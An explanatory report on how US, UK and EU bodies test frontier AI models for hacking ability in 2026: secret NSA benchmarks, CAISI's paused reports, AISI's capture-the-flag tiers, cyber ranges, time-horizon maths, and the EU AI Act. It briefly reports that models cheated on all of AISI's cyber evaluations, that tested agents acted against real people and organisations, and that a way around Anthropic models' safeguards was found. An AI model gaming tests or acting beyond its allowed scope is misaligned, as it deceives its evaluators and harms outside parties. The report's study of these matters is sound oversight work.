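In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new executive order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within government. Gizmodo, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The newspaper's unnamed sources described a dispute inside the administration, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the pause.

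ABC News's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. Either the halt was short or officials made an exception for Chinese models.

The order may have changed little for American models, because CAISI had not published a separate evaluation of any American model since its relaunch. But the order meant that CAISI could not start publishing them. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The public could read 21 pages on a Chinese model's weaknesses but nothing comparable about the American models that CAISI had tested before release.

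### A new name and a line to the White House

In September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. That order is why the centre's latest name, CAISSI, ends in "SI". Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry.

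Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News, which carried the story. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

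Both could happen, since an office that gives the centre more money also gains more say over its work. The informality of the request is a separate problem. A written order would at least show who may see a draft finding and who may change it. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a report reflects what the testers found.

### Draft guidance on uplift

On 24 November 2026 the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

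A guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model helps people, would fill a gap in CAISI's published work. ExploitBench, the capture-the-flag tasks and "The Last Ones" all measure what a model can do by itself, but several companies' thresholds depend on uplift. If developers and governments measured it in the same way, outsiders could at least compare the companies' results. A guide wouldn't settle how much uplift is too much, and each company would still choose whether to follow it.

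### Who can stop the testing

Companies can withdraw from voluntary testing, but in 2026 the disruption came from the government. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, and OpenAI lobbied for CAISI, while officials replaced the centre's director, restricted its publications and made its chain of command less clear. This doesn't prove that the companies' consent is firm, because CAISI can't block a release and developers therefore give up little by cooperating. A request to hold back a profitable model would test their consent more, but there is no public record of CAISI making one.

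The companies' consent is also less free than the word "voluntary" implies. In June 2026, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts, the government allowed only citizens access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The government is also a large customer, and CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems that the government may buy. A company that refused CAISI's tests would have to consider how other parts of the government might respond. These pressures may keep companies cooperating, but they also give companies a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in office.

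Relying on executive policy let the administration renegotiate two agreements and add three more without waiting for Congress, and it let CAISI assess a new Chinese model within weeks. But it also let officials halt CAISI's reports with an instruction they never had to publish or defend. A statute could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings, but the testing still had no statutory mandate when Fall left in August.

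## How does the NSA's classified testing of AI models work?

The NSA's role in testing comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Trump told officials to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and he put the NSA's director in charge of setting the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to let the government examine such a model before other outsiders get it. The order is public, but the test, the score and the detailed rules for companies are secret. Most of what the public knows about how the scheme works in practice comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

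### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed it after companies complained of overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reported that an outline of that version gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the fear was that such a long review would hold American companies back against China. The signed order has a 30-day limit but keeps most of the earlier structure.

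Officials had also spent months discussing how large the NSA's role should be. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that can hack. He wanted the Commerce Department to be involved too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Trump gave the main decision to the NSA and told Commerce to contribute through NIST.

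### The secret benchmark

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) share the work.

Trump's order leaves the design of the test to officials. It doesn't specify which tasks a model must attempt, how much computing it gets or whether its safeguards stay on, and those choices can change a score substantially. Secrecy has some technical advantages, because a model can't have memorised secret answers and a developer can't adjust a model to score just below a secret threshold. But secrecy also prevents the developer from repeating the test to look for mistakes. Officials share their assessments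 only "as appropriate", so a company may not see everything the government found about its model.

The order is slightly unclear about who applies the threshold. Officials must "determine the threshold", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold but not decide which models exceed it. Under a later clause, developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects to one official holding them. Most news reports also describe the director as doing both.

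Nguyen considers defining a covered frontier model the hardest part of carrying out the order. A model that looks ordinary when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and a real network. Too narrow a definition will let dangerous models reach the public without a review, while too broad a definition will use up the government's few qualified experts on harmless ones.

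### Thirty days, and who comes next

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days allows a lot of automated testing, but AISI once spent two weeks just improving the software around a single model, so a tester starting from nothing could spend half that time on elicitation.

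The government must protect what it receives, including from leaks by its own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also notes that the order provides no new money and relies on agencies' existing resources.

The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together, so that the people who run critical infrastructure can find and fix flaws in their systems first. Trump also told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Ferren doubts that this head start will achieve much by itself, because finding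 flaws is often the easy part and many small operators struggle to install patches.

Officials have published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although early access could be very valuable to a bank or security firm. Until mid-2026, companies largely chose their own early users. In July, unnamed people told reporters that the administration might require explicit government approval of each partner, according to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. A White House official replied that testing was voluntary and the government did not approve releases.

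### The clause against licensing

The last part of section 3 rules out reading it to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way in any case, because he cited no statute that would support one.

This clause protects companies less than it seems to. It limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws and bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. So the order creates no licensing power, but it doesn't stop an agency from blocking a model under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order.

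### Export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public (Brennan Center, 2026). Amazon then raised concerns with the administration about a way around the models' safeguards that could have let people use the models to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.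 Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cited a copy of the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear some basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

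It is unclear what testing, if any, the decision was based on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI has published no such evaluation, so outsiders can't check Kessler's account. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

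On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". It was not clear how Anthropic had dealt with the safeguards problem. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick later withdrew the controls on both models.

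OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" to release the model broadly, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for future models.

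### The framework that officials finished in August

The August framework was supposed to be that process. An unnamed White House official said on 3 August that it had been ready by the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

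The White House went through the framework's text with companies on 4 August, and nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people familiar with those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports them as saying that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. The order defines covered models differently, mentioning only cyber capabilities and a classified threshold. If their account is accurate, officials may have considerable room to decide which models count.

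According to the same sources, the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log in detail who used them. Employees would have limited access during the 30 days, although the report doesn't make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the rule to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a significant restriction, since companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them. If the rule covers only government staff, it is an ordinary precaution.

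Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, which spreads the work but may make it hard for a company that gets a bad result to learn who reached it. The offices involved have not always agreed. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* cited unnamed sources who described a worsening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over how to respond to AI.

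Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model is a better guide to what customers will get. But by then the developer has announced a release date and signed up customers, and has less time to change the training if the NSA finds something alarming.

### Why leaving out open-weight models matters

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The August framework excludes open models, and it reportedly also rules out any reading that would restrict them after their release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) likewise reported that the White House had told major developers the programme would not cover open-weight models.

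There is a practical case for the exclusion. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which are unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and American agencies can download those models after release. The exclusion also spares smaller American developers a review while they try to catch up.

However, a check before release is most valuable for open-weight models. If the NSA finds a problem in a closed model after release, the company can still restrict access or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the framework, an American company could publish such a model with strong hacking abilities without being invited to submit it for testing first.

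Some of the companies that the exclusion exempts from testing are unhappy about it too. According to Nolan, they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

### Who takes part

Companies at the August briefing included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Nolan reported that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. Companies could agree to it without yet having submitted a model. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency was talking to the leading developers, but he didn't name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system, so his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

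The NSA has not publicly designated any model as a covered frontier model. It may have done so in secret, since the order does not require an announcement. The NSA has published no finding on GPT-6 Astra, which seems an obvious candidate because OpenAI placed it at its own highest danger level in September.

### What the NSA wants from the models

Kosiba said at the same event that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. The remark covers more than testing. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network or examining a model for security. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

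The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview before it took on a role in evaluating AI models. Two unnamed sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said the agency was working with the model by April, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials later told *The New York Times* that the agency was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

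This experience should make the NSA a better tester, because its staff know what a serious attack requires. It also gives the agency an interest in the outcome, because a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks is useful to the NSA, especially while few others have it. On its website, the NSA describes its centre for AI security in more defensive terms, saying that the centre aims to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems and to promote good security practice.

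The NSA may not have enough computers to test frontier models well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money for facilities to house the newest chips, and that they ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. A tester short of chips has to give each model fewer attempts and less computation, which can make the model look weaker than it is.

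### Is the scheme voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also sees a "de facto licensing regime". The best evidence for their view is Kessler's reply in July to a congressman who asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. Kessler, who administers export controls, was publicly presenting them as a reason to join a voluntary scheme.

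The June episode by itself is weaker evidence. Lutnick was not punishing Anthropic for refusing a test under the order. The framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI. OpenAI's limited launch lasted about two weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The episode did show that the government could take a model off the market within days, on legal grounds that no court had tested.

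On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, the government already exercises much of the power that the order disclaims. But VandeHei named neither his sources nor the models, and he didn't say whether these decisions came from the order's process, export controls or private persuasion.

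VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption. Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same day, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

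The administration's public message had been quite different. Trump gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House on 29 September, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises one of the terms as "police yourselves".

A company deciding whether to submit a model must weigh Kessler's warning against how little the order offers in return. The order doesn't protect a developer that cooperates from a later export control letter, or let it appeal the NSA's finding. Under a licensing law, a company could at least expect to know the standard it had to meet.

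## How does Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models?

Britain's AISI has published enough of its method for outsiders to work out what its scores mean, whereas the NSA keeps its test, threshold and results secret. Like the NSA, AISI relies on developers to hand over their models. It is a research body without regulatory powers, so it can't order a company to submit a model, fix a flaw or delay a release.

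### AISI's place in government

AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At the end of November 2026 its website still listed it as part of that department, but responsibility for AI had moved by then. In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in the Cabinet Office and in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published that month, also announced Leung's appointment as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister.

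AISI's directors can also reach the prime minister. They wrote to Andy Burnham in late November, and AISI posted the message on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

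AISI shares the work on hacking with the NCSC, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses. They have also published joint work on how defenders can use AI. In October 2026 ministers were drawing on both bodies to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

This division of labour avoids a problem with the American scheme, in which the NSA assesses models that it also wants to use, some of them against foreign networks. AISI does no spying, so it has less reason to value a model that is good at spying, although it works closely with an agency that might value one.

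### How AISI gets the models

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release. But Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs were worried by accounts of AISI failing to get some models in time. By the end of that year, AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

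Companies get free expert testing in return. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI assesses their safeguards, suggests repairs, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate, since a flaw AISI finds in private costs them less than one a customer or criminal finds later.

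In September 2026 the arrangement nearly broke down under pressure from Washington. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models before release because it wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

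British ministers spent the next few weeks lobbying the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A day later Narayan told Parliament that AISI had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He didn't name any OpenAI or Anthropic models, but AISI's December results on two OpenAI models suggest that cooperation with OpenAI had resumed.

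The companies' consent is not enough to guarantee AISI access to their models. Nearly all of the most important models it tests are American, and for a few weeks it looked as if the American government could block its access with a request. CAISI and the NSA don't face that problem because they are American agencies.

### Narrow tasks in four tiers

AISI starts with what it calls its narrow suite, which had 96 capture-the-flag tasks in July 2026. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, breaking into web applications, attacking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. For comparisons over time, it uses a fixed subset of 70 so that changes to the tasks can't affect the scores.

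| Tier | Typical human solver | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In its July tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reported the average success rate. This is stricter than OpenAI's scoring for ExploitBench, where one full success in five attempts earned full marks. But an attacker might care more about the best attempt than the average, because one working break-in is enough.

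The subset's top tier has only eight tasks, all rated expert. Each is worth 12.5 percentage points of that tier's score, so a single task can make two models look quite different.

The tiers make progress easy to describe. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the models it tested in early 2024 solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks on average. By late 2025, newer models solved half, and one had completed an expert task for the first time in AISI's testing.

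### Ranges without defenders

AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, where each step of an attack makes the next one possible. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, the model faces about 20 machines spread over four subnets (partly isolated sections of a network). AISI usually gives a model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, then plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. The plot shows whether a model stalled or was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

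It doesn't show why a model stalls. A model may lack the skill for the next step, or have it but lose track of its plan after hours of work. The difference matters for forecasting, because better software around the model might fix the second problem without any new hacking ability.

The ranges have no defenders, no security software that tries to block the intruder, and no penalty for setting off alarms. In May 2026 AISI said it would add active defences, but Zero Energy still had no security team in December.

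### How to calculate a cyber time horizon

A success rate means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, so AISI also converts its results into a cyber time horizon. It uses a method from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The method requires data on how long a skilled person takes to do each task and how often the model succeeds at it.

Take an invented model that makes 90 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

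| Human time | Successes in 90 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80 | 8 to 1 |
| 32 minutes | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| 128 minutes | 30 | 1 to 2 |
| 512 minutes | 10 | 1 to 8 |

In all four rows, the odds of success equal 64 divided by the human time in minutes, so the odds fall to a quarter each time the task gets four times longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the model's 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon, where the odds are even, is 64 minutes.

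Real results never line up this neatly. In general, the odds of success are (h ÷ t)^b, where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and b that best fit the results. To see how much the answer depends on luck, AISI repeats the calculation on 1,000 randomly redrawn sets of its tasks and runs, and reports the spread of the answers.

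The example also shows why a time horizon needs to be reported with its success rate. The same invented model has a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate and a little over an hour at 50%, and a careless writer could put either figure in a headline.

The method fails when a model is too good for the tasks, because AISI needs to find the point where success drops to 80%. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks would take a person between eight and 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for them. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, but the limit means the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

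### The doubling time

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months, a figure it published in December as an upper bound, meaning that progress might be faster. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the November pace and about 94 minutes at the February pace.

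Part of that apparent speed-up may come from the choice of dates. The December report's chart starts in early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The December chart also relied on experts' guesses at how long each task takes, while the later work used some real timings. But the faster figure doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

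Other groups have found similar doubling times. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Because the groups used different tasks, their agreement is better evidence than AISI's curve alone, but all three used METR's method and would share any flaw in it.

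Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trend lines. In May 2026 AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. None of the posts it had listed by late October announced a newer doubling time for hacking. One from the summer reported that raising the computing limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the 4.7-month doubling time is specific to the test and computing limit used. I think it describes 2025 reasonably well but is a poor basis for predicting 2027.

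### How far behind are open-weight models?

How soon anyone can download a model with frontier hacking ability matters more to defenders than how fast the frontier advances. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

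AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In all four tiers of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Giving the models 20 times as many tokens and the full set of 96 tasks didn't change which models matched.

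The gap was wider on the ranges. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" until step 11, then stalled, and on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the headline estimate slightly understates its lag. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges.

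The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only against targets that the weaker model can sometimes beat, but many networks are badly defended. Refusals hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again.

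The gap may be smaller than it looks, because AISI didn't put special effort into getting the best out of the open-weight models. But the closed models they had caught up with all came out before the jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could. That was about five months after Mythos Preview appeared, which fits AISI's range, although Anthropic used different tests.

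### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, but its report that month combined the results into trends and deliberately did not rank models or developers. In 2026 it began publishing more about individual models, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. It also releases much of its testing software for free. Inspect, the toolkit it released in 2024, lets other evaluators run tests in the same way, and *Updates on AISI's work* lists several later tools for reading transcripts and deciding how many runs a test needs.

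The institute has also published embarrassing material, including a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations and an account of an August 2026 incident in which agents being tested acted against real people and organisations.

AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen, and because a good hacking exercise could teach people to hack. It also doesn't publish all its findings. There is no public list of the dozens of vulnerabilities it reported to developers, so outsiders can't check how serious they were or whether the companies fixed them.

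Another limit is the delay before AISI publishes its results. It reached its 4.7-month estimate in February but published it in May, and it did not publish its 2025 figures on open-weight models until July 2026. Ministers and the NCSC may have had these results sooner, but hospitals and small firms planning their defences were working from an estimate that AISI had already replaced.

### The law that ministers promised

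By early December 2026 Britain still had no law requiring developers to let AISI test their models. In an earlier reply to MPs who had examined AI governance, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

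These two promises are separate, though people often confuse them. A statutory footing would write AISI's existence and duties into law, and the government's stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Any power to demand a model would have had to come from the binding rules.

The government then became less keen on both. In July 2025 the minister Clark (2025) was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026) gave much the same answer in April in *Artificial Intelligence*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were struggling to agree how far new rules should go. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, aims to protect essential services. Narayan was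 considering additions on AI incidents and near misses, but he didn't propose a power to test models.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to halt a release. The committee argues that goodwill doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. On 30 November Burnham offered four principles, including independent verification, and called for an international agreement in 2027. The next day, Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) noted that the government still wouldn't commit to new laws.

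Regulating AI at the point of use works badly for hacking, because the user to worry about is a criminal whom no regulator supervises. It makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, where a regulator already oversees the employer or the hospital. In evidence to UK Parliament, a government witness made the better argument that fixed rules may suit AI poorly, so the state should build up its own expertise through AISI and then regulate quickly where things go wrong. AISI's experience partly supports this, since its hardest tasks became too easy within months, and a test written into an Act of Parliament would have become outdated just as fast. But Parliament could legislate for access to models and leave the choice of tests to AISI.

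If companies were legally compelled to cooperate, AISI might also lose some of the help it gets now. Anthropic sent it a newer version of Mythos Preview after the first round of tests, and that version did better. A company that is only complying might hand over only what the law requires. But a statute could protect AISI from interference by its own government. American officials paused CAISI's public reports with an instruction, and British law would not clearly prevent a minister from doing the same to AISI.

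The hardest problem for a British law is that most of the leading developers are, as the committee acknowledges, in the United States and China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. In September the companies were responding to a request from their own government. A British statute would have given them a legal reason to refuse that request, but it would also have subjected them to conflicting demands from two governments, one of which can restrict their exports.

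## Where does the law require testing or give regulators access?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU to test them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. British ministers have put off a similar law. American states rely more on public disclosure and audits, while China's main rules for chatbots focus on the content that models produce for the public.

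### What the AI Act requires on hacking

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model.

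The Act leaves the practical details to a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to examine four risks, including "cyber offence". This is the risk that a model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, either by making hacking much easier for people who couldn't do it before or by making attacks much more damaging.

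The Code covers more kinds of hacking risk than some companies' own policies. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe a model that automates hacking, but the Code also covers one that makes human hackers much more effective. Anthropic's July 2026 policy made it optional for its risk reports to cover hacking, but Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must still assess the danger before putting a model on the European market. The Code lets each company define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so two companies could run equally good tests, get the same result and reach different decisions, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

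The Code is more specific about how to test. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could. If a scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, a quick run with basic tools isn't enough. But the company writes the scenarios, so a company that leaves out foreign intelligence services can justify a weaker test.

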